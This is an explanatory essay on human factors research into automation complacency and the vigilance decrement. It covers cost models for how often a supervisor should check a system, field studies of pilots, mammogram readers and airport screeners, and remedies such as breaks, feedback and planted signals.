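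The physicians who answered first pose a problem for any account based on checking alone. They had listened to every recording and reached their own conclusions before seeing the AI's recommendation, so by the usual definition they were not complacent. They then gave up correct answers because the AI disagreed with them. Researchers call this automation bias, and they cannot distinguish it from a failure to look if they count only the system failures people catch.

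## Does poorer checking cancel the gain from a more reliable system?

A person who checks a very reliable system less often may be making good use of their time. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, raised this objection to the research on complacency, first with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and then alone in 2003. Someone with several things to watch will miss some failures even if they divide their attention optimally, because they will sometimes be looking elsewhere. So a missed failure proves complacency only if the person checked less often than an ideal monitor would have. Moray called monitoring at the ideal rate "eutactic", monitoring less often "complacent", and monitoring more often "sceptical".

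In the 1992 flight simulation, a gauge fault that the automation missed stayed on the screen for ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every twenty seconds would catch only half of these faults, even if they noticed every fault that was showing when they looked. If they needed the rest of their attention for the target and the fuel tanks, that might be the best anyone could do, but the catch rate alone can't show whether it was.

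Moray and Inagaki also disliked the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation consultancy, quotes their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for behaviour that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". As an example of how freely investigators use the label, the article notes that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75 percent of the track-worker accidents and incidents it examined going back to 2005. Investigators who start from accidents don't see how often the same habits saved time and did no harm.

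### How often an ideal monitor would look

Moray's test requires a standard for how often people should look. John Senders proposed one in the 1960s, based on the theorem that reconstructing a fluctuating signal requires sampling it at least twice per cycle of its fastest component. If that component completes W cycles a second (the signal's bandwidth), an ideal observer should look at least 2W times a second. For example, if a pointer never swings back and forth faster than once every ten seconds, the observer should look at it at least every five seconds.

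In Senders's 1964 experiment, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The faster a dial moved, the more often they looked at it. The relationship was almost linear, with a slope of 2.44, close to the 2 that the theory requires. He later published results from five other students who watched six dials. Their line was just as straight, but its slope was only 0.61. This line implies that they looked at the slowest dial about 12 times a minute when they needed fewer than 4 looks, and at the fastest about 28 times when they needed 58.

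Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and got very similar results. Modern eye-tracking also showed that students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, so they weren't following a fixed schedule. The slope also depended on the layout of the dials. It was 1.00 when the fastest dials were in the middle of the screen and 0.44 in the layout that required the most eye movement.

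The ideal rate of looking is uncertain by a factor of two, because an observer who can see how fast a pointer is moving, as well as where it is, needs only W looks a second instead of 2W. By the lower standard, the students with six dials looked at the fastest one about as often as they should have.

Moray's test has a further difficulty. Nothing in these experiments was automated, so anyone who looked at the fast dials too rarely was not relying on a machine. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, people who had to predict a randomly varying quantity, and were penalized for each sample, also departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways. Checking less than an ideal monitor is therefore not enough to show complacency either. An experimenter also needs to know how often people check without automation.

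### When looking has a cost

Senders's rule gives the number of looks needed to follow a signal, but following the signal that closely may not be worth the effort. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Sheridan (1970) asked how long a supervisor should wait between samples to get the greatest overall benefit. His method calculates in advance how much a new sample is likely to improve the supervisor's decisions.

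A much simpler model conveys the idea. Suppose failures occur at random, λ times an hour on average, and each costs D dollars for every hour it goes unnoticed. A look costs k dollars and always reveals a failure. If the supervisor looks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is

k/T + λDT/2

This is lowest when

T = √(2k / λD)

Suppose each check costs $2 and an unnoticed failure costs $1,600 an hour. If the system fails once every 100 hours, the supervisor should check every 30 minutes. If it fails once every 1,000 hours, the best interval is about 95 minutes. A supervisor who checks at these intervals takes about 47 minutes on average to notice a failure in the more reliable system, compared with 15 in the less reliable one. But over 1,000 hours, the total time that failures go unnoticed drops from 150 minutes to about 47.

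*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a cost model to earlier results from a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so the ideal evidently depends on which costs the modeller includes. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a more costly way, but they became more efficient with time. The researchers considered this inconsistent with complacency. This finding counts against the idea that people grow more complacent as they get used to a machine, but people who relied on the automation too much at first and slowly corrected themselves would show the same pattern.

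Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied to Moray in a 2010 review. They accepted that complacency must mean monitoring less than some standard, and added that it should visibly affect performance. They also argued that some experiments had met Moray's requirement, especially the one using a simulated life-support system, where the readings needed to verify each diagnosis provided an exact standard.

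This is a good answer to the criticism that researchers had no standard, but it doesn't fully answer Moray, whose ideal monitor might also skip some checks. Whether people were wrong to skip them depends on how much time and attention the checks would have taken and what they would have prevented.

### When one check is worth making

Many monitors judge separate cases instead of watching a dial. Suppose someone reviews payments prepared by an automated system. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *h* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it and *k* the cost of the check. The check is worth making if

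p × h × L > k

The left-hand side is the average saving from one check. In this illustration, a wrong payment costs $10,000, a check catches half the errors, and each check costs $2 of the reviewer's time.

| Failure rate | Average saving per check | Cost of a check | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5.00 | $2.00 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.50 | $2.00 | No |

The break-even failure rate is 1 in 2,500. A reviewer who stops checking when the rate reaches 1 in 10,000 will miss every failure but will not be complacent by Moray's standard.

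The quality of the check matters as much as the failure rate. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of the errors in the payments they check, the break-even point moves to one failure in 1,000. People tend to miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, so a more reliable system can weaken the case for checking in two ways, by leaving fewer failures to find and by making each one harder to catch.

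The rule leaves out false alarms. If checking wrongly stops one good payment in a hundred, and each false alarm costs $100 to sort out, that adds about $1 to the average cost of a check.

A more serious problem is that it also assumes the reviewer knows the failure rate. Suppose the rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 without anyone being told. A reviewer who checks every payment and catches half of the errors will find the first one after about 200 payments, when about two errors have occurred. A reviewer who checks one payment in twenty will need about 4,000 payments, and about 40 errors will have occurred by then. A reviewer who has stopped checking will learn of the change only when someone notices the losses. Some checks that cost more than they save on average can therefore be worth making, because they show whether the system has changed.

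### How many failures get through

The number of failures that nobody catches is

uncaught failures = actions × failure rate × miss rate

The miss rate is one minus the catch rate. The calculation is the same whether the monitor misses failures because of watching too long, the rarity of failures or trust in the machine. The table uses illustrative figures to compare a 99 percent reliable system with a 99.9 percent reliable replacement.

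| | Actions | Failures | Catch rate | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 10,000 | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| New system, as planned | 10,000 | 10 | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| New system, with poorer checking | 10,000 | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| New system, used ten times as much | 100,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

Poorer checking cancels some of the gain, but most of it remains. The new system reduces uncaught failures from 30 to 8, even though the monitor catches a much smaller share of failures. A planner who assumed the catch rate would stay at 70 percent would expect only 3 uncaught failures.

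Poorer checking could not have cancelled the gain here. Even if nobody had checked the new system, 10 failures would have got through, far fewer than 30. A tenfold drop in failures outweighs any decline in checking if the monitor was already missing more than one failure in ten. But a monitor who caught 95 percent of the old system's failures would have let only 5 through, and the new system with poorer checking would then be worse.

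Most of the catch rates in the experiments are well below 90 percent. In Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure study, for example, students doing all three flight tasks caught 83 percent of failures when they worked by hand. If they had then stopped checking altogether, a sixfold drop in failures would have kept the number of missed failures from rising.

In the third row of the table, the whole system is safer than before, but the person watching it adds almost nothing. The monitor stopped 70 failures with the old system and stops only two with the new one, so removing the monitor would raise the number of uncaught failures only from 8 to 10. The new system can fairly be defended because fewer failures get through, but not because a human is monitoring it. The monitor does miss four failures in five, though this doesn't show that the old system was safer.

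Whether the monitor is still worth paying for depends on why the catch rate is so low. At the earlier figures of $10,000 per failure and $2 per check, stopping two failures saves $20,000. If the monitor examines all 10,000 actions and overlooks most of the failures, the checks also cost $20,000, so the monitor saves nothing overall. If they examine only 40 percent of the actions and catch half of the failures in that group, the catch rate is still 20 percent, but the checks cost $8,000, so the monitor saves $12,000 overall.

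### When trust leads to more use

People usually give a system more to do once they trust it. If the new system handles ten times as many actions, 80 failures get through, compared with 30 before. The total passes 30 once the system handles more than 37,500 actions. This assumes that the catch rate stays at 20 percent, which is optimistic if the same person reviews all the extra work.

Each action is still safer than before, since the old system let through 3 failures per thousand actions and the new one lets through 0.8. Whether 80 failures are worse than 30 depends on who, if anyone, did the other 90,000 actions before. If people did them by hand and got one in 500 wrong, they made 180 errors, and handing the work over prevented more than half of them. If nobody did them, the additional failures are new harm that must be weighed against the value of the extra work.

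### Rare failures that cost more

Counting failures treats them all as equally bad. If each of the new system's failures does four times as much damage as one of the old system's, 8 new failures do more damage than 30 old ones. This could easily happen, because designers are likely to fix common failures first, since they see them most often, and leave the unusual ones. Unusual failures aren't necessarily more harmful, but people are less likely to have prepared for them.

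An average failure rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose ordinary errors cost $10,000 each and occur once in 10,000 payments, while catastrophic errors cost $10 million each and occur once in 100,000. A check that catches half of each kind saves an average of 50 cents per payment on ordinary errors and $50 on catastrophic ones. If the check costs $2, it is well worth making, almost entirely because of the catastrophic errors. A reviewer handling sixty payments an hour would see one of these about once in 1,700 hours, which is most of a working year.

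This holds only if the reviewer can catch the catastrophic error. A reviewer who has learned what ordinary errors look like may not recognize it, just as players of the baggage-screening game missed most of the rarest items. If the reviewer catches only one catastrophic error in a hundred, the average saving from both kinds of error falls to $1.50, which is less than the cost of the check.

*Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011), an economics paper, tries to explain why so many people were unprepared for the global financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. It models people who plan for different situations but can process only a limited amount of information. In the model, people are unprepared for a situation if it is improbable, if the right action in it is unrelated to the right action in normal times, and if each person has more reason to act in a certain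 way when others do too. The first two conditions also apply to someone who approves nearly every case and must occasionally stop one. The third may apply when several people review the same work, since there is less point in one of them preparing for an emergency if the others won't act on a warning. The model is about planning, though, and doesn't show how well people would detect a failure in front of them.

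### Who bears the loss

The checking rule includes the whole loss, whoever bears it, but a reviewer may consider only their own share. Suppose they bear 1 percent of a $10,000 loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus, and each check costs them $2 in effort or lost output. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a check that catches half of the errors saves $5 on average, but only five cents of that goes to the reviewer. Checking is worthwhile overall if more than one payment in 2,500 is wrong, but it is in the reviewer's own interest only if more than one in 25 is wrong.

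Most people are not that calculating, and professional pride or concern for others can make up much of the difference. Conversely, a reviewer who would be fired for a single missed error but faces no penalty for delays has reason to check far more than the rule recommends.

In a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance summarizes, the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones proposed that investigators stop using the label "complacency" and ask instead whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. In the checking rule, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are has the wrong *p*, which accurate information about failures could correct. More information won't give a reviewer a reason to check if they already know the failure rate but bear little of the loss.

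An employer can change the reviewer's incentives by auditing some of their decisions. *A Note on Strategic Sampling in Agencies* analyses samples taken mainly to deter poor work, and shows how to weigh the gain from a larger sample against its cost. But if a failure mostly harms customers or bystanders, an employer who considers only its own costs will audit too little, and may be satisfied with a reviewer who approves everything.

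## Does the decrement appear in real jobs?

Critics have argued for decades that the decline in detection depends on laboratory conditions and may hardly matter outside them. Unlike people taking the Clock Test, workers can often slow the task down, look at a signal again or stop for a rest, and most also have other things to do besides watch.

### The dispute over realism

In a 1987 article asking whether researchers were ready to recommend remedies, R. R. Mackie objected that people in real monitoring jobs seldom watch for long because other duties interrupt them (summarized in Casner and Schooler, *Vigilance impossible*, 2015). Laboratory signals are also much more frequent than many real ones. Mackworth's observers were shown about two dozen an hour, whereas someone reading screening mammograms in England sees about one cancer every two hours.

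In 2013 Peter Hancock argued that the experiments create the decrement, because experimenters impose a dull display and a fixed pace, which bore people and leave them no control over their work. He called the effect "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm caused by treatment.

Joel Warm and his colleagues had argued the opposite in the 1990s. They said automation makes jobs more like laboratory vigilance tasks, no matter how good the display is, because it turns people into supervisors of machines.

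Taken literally, Hancock's claim is too strong, because Coastal Command noticed the decline among its own radar operators. But the evidence from that job is limited. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, note that the wartime report gives few details of its methods and does not state how many operators it covered. They count only three other studies of people at work, although a medical database contains about 600 papers on the decrement. They missed at least one, an airport study from 2016. In one of the three they count, researchers added simulated aircraft to live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 radar operators.

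### Pilots who monitor other pilots

In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became so absorbed in a burned-out indicator light that they did not notice the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by formally assigning one of the two pilots to monitor. This pilot's duties include calling out certain altitudes as the aircraft climbs or descends.

Casner and Schooler tested sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. In a full-motion simulator, each pilot monitored three stretches of flight lasting about 16 minutes while a colleague flew. About every two minutes, the experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

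The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25 percent). They did not do significantly worse on the third callout of a stretch than on the first. But there were only about 47 callouts at each point, so the comparison has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and a decline as large as the one Mackworth found could easily have gone undetected.

Other duties had a much clearer effect. Pilots made 82 percent of the callouts due while they were only monitoring, but 42 percent of those due while they were talking or operating equipment.

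The pilots' thoughts also mattered, but in a more complicated way. The table shows how many callouts they had made just before reporting each kind of thought.

| Next reported thought | Callouts made during arrival | Callouts made during approach |
|---|---|---|
| About the flight | 91% | 70% |
| About something else | 68% | 92% |

During an arrival, one altitude follows another with few gaps, so a pilot whose mind wanders is likely to miss something. During an approach, pilots often have to wait for instructions from air traffic control. They had 32 of their 38 reported off-task thoughts during these waits, which suggests that they let their minds wander when they knew nothing was due. The link with the misses is indirect, however, because each report came up to two minutes after the callout, so we don't know what the pilots were thinking when they missed one.

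Pilots' minds wandered as much at the beginning of a stretch of monitoring as later on. Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced pilots already know how seldom the job will need their attention, whereas volunteers in a laboratory have to learn this. Inattention probably caused some of the pilots' misses, but because it did not increase over time, those misses were not a vigilance decrement.

The pilots' off-task thoughts also bear on automation complacency, because they seem to have depended more on whether a pilot was responsible for the aircraft than on whether a machine was flying it. Monitoring pilots' minds wandered about as often when a colleague was flying by hand as when the aircraft was on its highest level of automation. At that level, pilots reported off-task thoughts 41 percent of the time when they were monitoring and 21 percent when they were officially the one flying.

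### Two hours with four drones

A simulation of unmanned-aircraft control produced a late decline. Each of 131 students spent two hours supervising four simulated aircraft and checking a computer's answers to questions about images. One task was to count green diamonds, and the other was to decide whether the computer had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked very similar to friendly ones. The computer was right 87 percent of the time for about half of the students and 60 percent of the time for the rest.

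Accuracy with the diamonds went up and down without a lasting decline. With the tanks, students using the less reliable computer held steady for 45 minutes, did worse for the next hour and recovered in the final 15 minutes. Students using the more reliable computer did worse for a shorter time.

The late recovery is hard to explain if the students had run out of mental resources, because they had not rested. They could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes, and probably made a last effort. They also became less likely to accept the computer's answers about the tanks, so growing complacency does not explain the decline either. The experiment's accuracy measure combined misses and false alarms, so it can't show whether the students had become stricter or less sensitive.

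Two earlier simulations support Hancock's emphasis on control. In the 2005 simulation, people watching for threats to an unmanned aircraft detected fewer of them as time passed, over about half an hour. In a 2007 follow-up, participants could destroy each threat they detected, and the decline disappeared.

### More than a million mammograms

The largest test of the decrement in real work took place in England's breast-screening programme, where two specialists read each woman's mammograms. They read in batches of about 35 women. Each batch takes 20 to 30 minutes, long enough for most of the decline usually seen in the laboratory to occur. Specialists who read a batch in the same order should both be least vigilant for the same women, so having one read it in reverse should mean that someone is fresh for every woman and that the pair finds more cancers.

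Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this for a year at 46 screening centres with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. A computer randomly assigned each batch to the same order or opposite orders for the first and second readings.

| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
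| Women recalled for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women. The confidence interval rules out a benefit that large, but not a slightly smaller one. In most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same in the 16 centres where the second reader could not.

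As individual readers worked through a batch, the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4 percent at the first case to 4.6 percent at the fortieth, but their chance of detecting a cancer stayed almost the same. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues had already seen a hint of this fall in recall at one centre, where seven readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten (*Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, 2012).

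The 2024 analysis followed readers for up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Most readers take over two hours to read that many. The analysis also counted cancers found in the three years after screening, so it included many that both readers had missed.

| Cases since last break | Women recalled | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 74 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 61 seconds |
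| 200 | 3.24% | 55 seconds |

The same pattern appeared when specialists read batches in reverse order, so it was not caused by the more worrying mammograms coming first. It also appeared among sessions of similar length, so it cannot be explained by only quick and confident readers working for long periods.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that detection did not change, but their estimate is also consistent with a small decline. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra women (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8 percent, with a confidence interval from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about 3 percent.

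A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and more than 600,000 women found a small but statistically significant decline. The radiologists detected about 5 percent fewer cancers after 100 cases. This is very close to the English estimate of about 4 percent for the same number of cases, although the English paper contrasts the two results.

### What changed in the readers

A stricter criterion alone could produce the English results. Suppose one woman in a hundred has cancer and a reader initially recalls 80 percent of these women. For the overall recall rate to fall as it did, the false-alarm rate must drop from about 3.9 to 2.5 percent. If the reader's d′ stays at 2.6, *c* rises from 0.46 to about 0.65 and the hit rate falls from 80 to 74 percent, a relative fall of about 7 percent, which is close to the 8 percent estimated from the real data. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also calculated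 d′ and *c* for the readers, and favour a shift in criterion as the explanation.

They describe the change as an improvement in accuracy. In the example, the reader avoids about 136 unnecessary recalls per 10,000 women but misses about six more cancers, or one for every 23 recalls avoided. The second reader would catch some of those six. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman.

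The simplest version of expectancy theory can't explain the readers' shift, because specialists who read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year already know how rare cancer is. Yet after every break, they became more willing to recall women and then grew stricter again. They initially recalled about 5 percent of women after at least eight hours away and 4.7 percent after a break of at least 20 minutes.

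Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that long sessions, like rare targets, affect readers' decisions about when to report and when to stop looking. The shorter reading times fit this idea, but they might also reflect practice, as readers get used to the work again.

### Airport screening

Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and record whether screeners spot them, which gives researchers hit rates from ordinary shifts. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 of these images, which 1,482 screeners at a European airport saw over two years. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes.

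Screeners' hit rate declined during a session, and it declined faster when they judged more bags per minute. Screeners at the checkpoint found about 87 percent of the inserted items, and the decline over a session was small, roughly one percentage point based on the statistical model. Moving screeners to a quiet room away from the passengers raised the hit rate by about one percentage point but did not slow the decline.

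European rules require airport screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month trial at one airport, where the researchers had permission to extend this limit. In the trial, 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, while another 19 kept to about 20 minutes. The two groups detected almost the same share of inserted items, 85.5 and 85.7 percent.

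In the group with longer sessions, hits fell over time only when screeners judged bags quickly. Screeners also sent fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on, whatever their speed. Buser and colleagues describe a similar result from Meuter and Lacherez's 2016 airport study. Among screeners who judged more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate dropped from 94 to 92 percent after 20 minutes and to 87 percent after 30. At slower speeds it stayed the same.

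Longer sessions may be less safe than they appear here if an airport makes them compulsory. These screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. If tired screeners did stop, the data for the later minutes would come mostly from those who were still doing well. The screeners thought sessions of about half an hour were best.

Neither study could measure false alarms. The drop in hand searches suggests that screeners became less willing to flag something suspicious, as the mammogram readers did, but not all of those searches were false alarms, because some of the bags contained prohibited items.

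### A recent claim that the decline is everywhere

These results are hard to reconcile with *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026), which argues that human attention may have a fixed biological limit. The paper reports that performance declines consistently within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work, but accepts that experience and task design affect the size of the decline.

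Their claim about speed and consistency comes from a scoping review that Sharpe wrote with two other colleagues. They cite neither the mammography trial nor the airport studies, although healthcare is one of their five fields. Two of their examples, radiologists who were less accurate after a night shift and sailors who had more lapses when they slept badly, may reflect a lack of sleep rather than a vigilance decrement. A study in which lifeguards' performance fell after five minutes of continuous watching is more relevant.

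Sharpe and colleagues add that effect sizes often exceed 0.70, and conclude that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance. But their measure, partial eta squared, leaves out stable differences between people, which can be large. In Latscha and colleagues' airport model, time on task, workload, location and season together explained about 0.2 percent of the variation in hits. The two figures are not directly comparable, because single decisions vary much more than averages do, but the airport figure better shows how little time on task mattered on an ordinary shift.

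### Which jobs show a decline

| Task | Who sets the pace | How long a signal stays in view | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock Test | The machine | A moment | About 10% lower in the second half-hour |
| Drone simulation | The machine | Up to 20 or 30 seconds | Lower on the harder task after 45 minutes |
| Airport screening | The screener, under pressure from the queue | Usually until the screener decides | About one point lower in 20 minutes, more at high speed |
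| Mammograms | The reader | Until the reader decides | Little or none over 200 cases |

Detection declines least when people set their own pace and can look for as long as they need. If the image stays visible, a brief lapse in attention delays detection rather than causing a miss.

The airport results are the most useful evidence on pace, because screeners doing the same job got worse over time only, or mainly, when they worked quickly. This fits the laboratory finding that fast events make the decline worse. The results do not prove that a fast pace causes the decline, because the researchers measured pace by how many bags a screener judged per minute, which can rise because the queue is long or because the screener decides too hastily.

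The effect of expertise is harder to assess. The mammogram readers were all specialists, so their results can't show whether novices would have done worse. Experience reduced the lifeguards' decline but didn't eliminate it, and experienced pilots still missed a quarter of their callouts. High stakes don't seem to prevent the decline either, since it appeared in wartime radar operators, who had strong reason to stay alert.

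Breaks and other duties shorten the time people spend watching without interruption, but they can also lead to errors. Mammogram readers called back more healthy women for further tests after a break, and pilots missed more than half of the callouts that came due while they were busy with something else.

Warm was right that automation turns more people into supervisors, but supervisors do very different kinds of work. One who must catch a fault on a live gauge before it disappears works much like Mackworth's observers, while one who reviews finished cases, one at a time and at their own speed, works more like someone reading mammograms. The mammography and airport results are therefore reassuring mainly about how long such a reviewer can work. They don't show how carefully the reviewer would check cases that a reliable machine had already judged, because these specialists and screeners examined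 the images for themselves.

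## What keeps people detecting rare failures?

Most remedies treat only one of the three effects, and some make another one worse. A rest, for example, can help someone who has watched for too long, but it doesn't make signals more common or give anyone a reason to distrust a reliable machine. Nearly all remedies take time or produce more false alarms.

### Breaks and rotation

Breaks are the oldest remedy for the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's observers recovered fully after a half-hour break, and in 1958 H. M. Jenkins greatly reduced the decline with 30-second interruptions. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, one-minute breaks between blocks of a visual task restored performance. The researchers suspect that the breaks reduced mind-wandering and briefly raised motivation.

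*Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of breaks shorter than ten minutes, found that they did not reliably improve performance on mentally demanding tasks, though they made people less tired and improved clerical and creative work, more so when they were longer. What people do during a break may matter little. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* cites a review of five vigilance experiments in which pictures of nature did not restore performance significantly better than the comparison conditions.

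According to Buser and colleagues, Europe's 20-minute limit on X-ray screening probably derives from laboratory studies of vigilance, and was not based on research into that job. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* tested the limit with screeners who searched simulated cabin baggage for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Performance did not fall in either group, but the breaks made the hour less distressing.

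A screener who rests for ten minutes after every twenty spends a third of the shift away from the screen. Rotation puts that time to use if there is other useful work to do. Breaks can also lead to more false alarms. The mammogram readers in England called back more healthy women just after a break.

### Why feedback both helps and harms

Mackworth found that telling observers how well they were doing reduced or eliminated the decline over time. Yet in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every answer made people even more reluctant to report rare targets. Mackworth compared early and late parts of a watch in which signals were equally frequent throughout, while the pooled studies compared sessions with rare targets to sessions with common ones. Feedback could therefore reduce the decline during a watch and still make people more reluctant to report targets throughout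 it.

The invented observer with a d′ of 2 sees her hit rate fall from 69 to 52 percent as she learns how rare signals are. If feedback teaches her this at the start, she may detect 52 percent throughout, so her decline disappears but she finds fewer signals than before. Feedback could also keep her hit rate steady by preventing lapses, and then she would find more. The number of signals people detect overall therefore matters, as well as whether detection falls.

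The content of the feedback probably differed too. Mackworth's pointer jumped 3,600 times an hour, so confirming each correct decision not to press the key would have been impractical. Feedback on such a task must mainly cover signals and false reports. By contrast, in a search experiment where 2 percent of pictures contain a target, a person who always answers "absent" learns 98 times in 100 that they were right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this confirmation strengthens the tendency to answer "absent".

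This explanation fits both sets of results, though no experiment has tested it directly. It implies that a supervisor should tell people about the signals they missed and not congratulate them on every harmless item they passed.

Feedback about where people have looked doesn't seem to help. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes four experiments that used eye-tracking to show people which parts of a picture they had already examined. The feedback appeared to help in the first experiment but not in the other three, and in some cases it made performance worse.

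### False feedback, appeals and rewards

People become more willing to report rare targets if they believe they are missing too many. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) had untrained volunteers search 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block, the researchers told one group, whatever their real results, that they were missing about 40 percent of cancers and that most people missed 20 percent. These volunteers missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but they also raised more false alarms. Their criterion for reporting a cancer loosened, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no effect.

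In a second experiment, people also received false feedback that they were raising too many false alarms. False alarms still rose, and misses no longer fell reliably. False feedback is also hard to use at work, because employees who discover that their supervisor invented the figures are unlikely to believe later ones.

Honest appeals had mixed results. Volunteers who read about the importance of finding rare targets and signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer targets in a letter search, but the same pledge made no difference with mammograms. In the last experiment, a passage stressing that the research might help save lives did reduce missed cancers, without a detectable rise in false alarms. Each group had only 20 people, so the experiment needs repeating. Its result is consistent with Mackworth's finding that urging people to be attentive failed to stop the decline, because Kunar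 and colleagues measured misses over a whole session, not whether they increased with time.

Rewards should loosen observers' criterion by giving them more to lose from a miss. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment in which paying people for correct answers and penalizing misses restored their detection of rare targets, but it also cites two studies with contradictory findings. The unequal rewards in the paper's own study helped only partly, but they were just points towards entries in a £25 lottery, so larger payments might do more.

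### Making signals less rare

In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven ways of reducing misses in searches for rare targets. According to Peltier and Becker, only one worked: inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Chen and Howe (2016) describe the experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2 percent of which contained a target, and the researchers added ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained one. People missed no larger a share of targets when targets were rare than during the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same.

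Two later studies tested bursts on specialists who read cervical smears and on newly trained airport screeners. Both groups became more sensitive and adopted a looser criterion that lasted into the next stretch of rare targets. Bursts are one of the few remedies researchers have tested on people who do such work for a living.

The main drawback is that the effect fades within a few dozen items, according to Chen and Howe. If a burst of 40 items helps for the next 50, covering 10,000 real items would require 200 bursts, or 8,000 extra items. Even if the effect lasted for 100 items, about the distance between bursts in the 2007 experiment, covering them would require 4,000 extra items.

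Scattering the extra targets among the ordinary items may work just as well. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* compared the two methods with 102 students who searched for a letter T in 250 displays, 10 percent of which contained one. Adding 50 displays improved detection of the ordinary targets by about the same amount whether they came in one burst or were spread out.

Planted signals seem to help only if they resemble the real ones. In one experiment, students searched for two letters, T and O. When the planted displays contained only one of the letters, detection of that letter improved but detection of the other did not.

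| | Share of displays, without and with planting | Ordinary targets detected, without and with planting |
|---|---|---|
| Letter planted often | 10%, then 27.5% | 70.5%, then 78.9% |
| Letter planted seldom | 10%, then 12.5% | 66.9%, then 69.9% |

The three-point gain for the rarely planted letter could easily be due to chance. Eye-tracking suggested that planting helped more with the letter researchers planted more often because people looked first at shapes resembling it. They did not look at more shapes before giving up. This supports the idea that rarity affects which objects attract attention.

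Planting also worked without feedback. Students who received feedback on the planted displays detected 75 percent of targets overall, compared with 68 percent for those who didn't. But their advantage was not reliably larger in the block with feedback than in the block without it, so they may have been better at searching to begin with.

The planted signals didn't increase false alarms, but the students made so few that a looser criterion would have been hard to detect. The ordinary targets were also far more common than in most real monitoring jobs.

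Airports already add artificial weapon images to many baggage X-rays to measure screeners' hit rates. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that these images also make threats appear more often and give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. The screeners studied by Buser and colleagues saw an artificial weapon in about one image in 45. They learned at once that it was artificial, and someone then had to screen the bag again because the added image could have hidden a real threat.

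The probe-trial paper cites research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted this system compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the system's performance data are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check how much it helps or which settings work best.

### How many signals to plant

Suppose a person judges N items, S of which are real signals. To raise the prevalence to a share *q*, the number of signals to plant, *n*, must satisfy

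(S + n) / (N + n) = q

which gives

n = (qN − S) / (1 − q)

If ten of 10,000 items are real signals, the prevalence is 0.1 percent. Raising it to 5 percent takes (500 − 10) / 0.95, or about 516 planted signals. The person then judges 10,516 items containing 526 signals, only ten of which are real. At sixty items an hour, the planted signals add nearly nine hours to about 167 hours of work.

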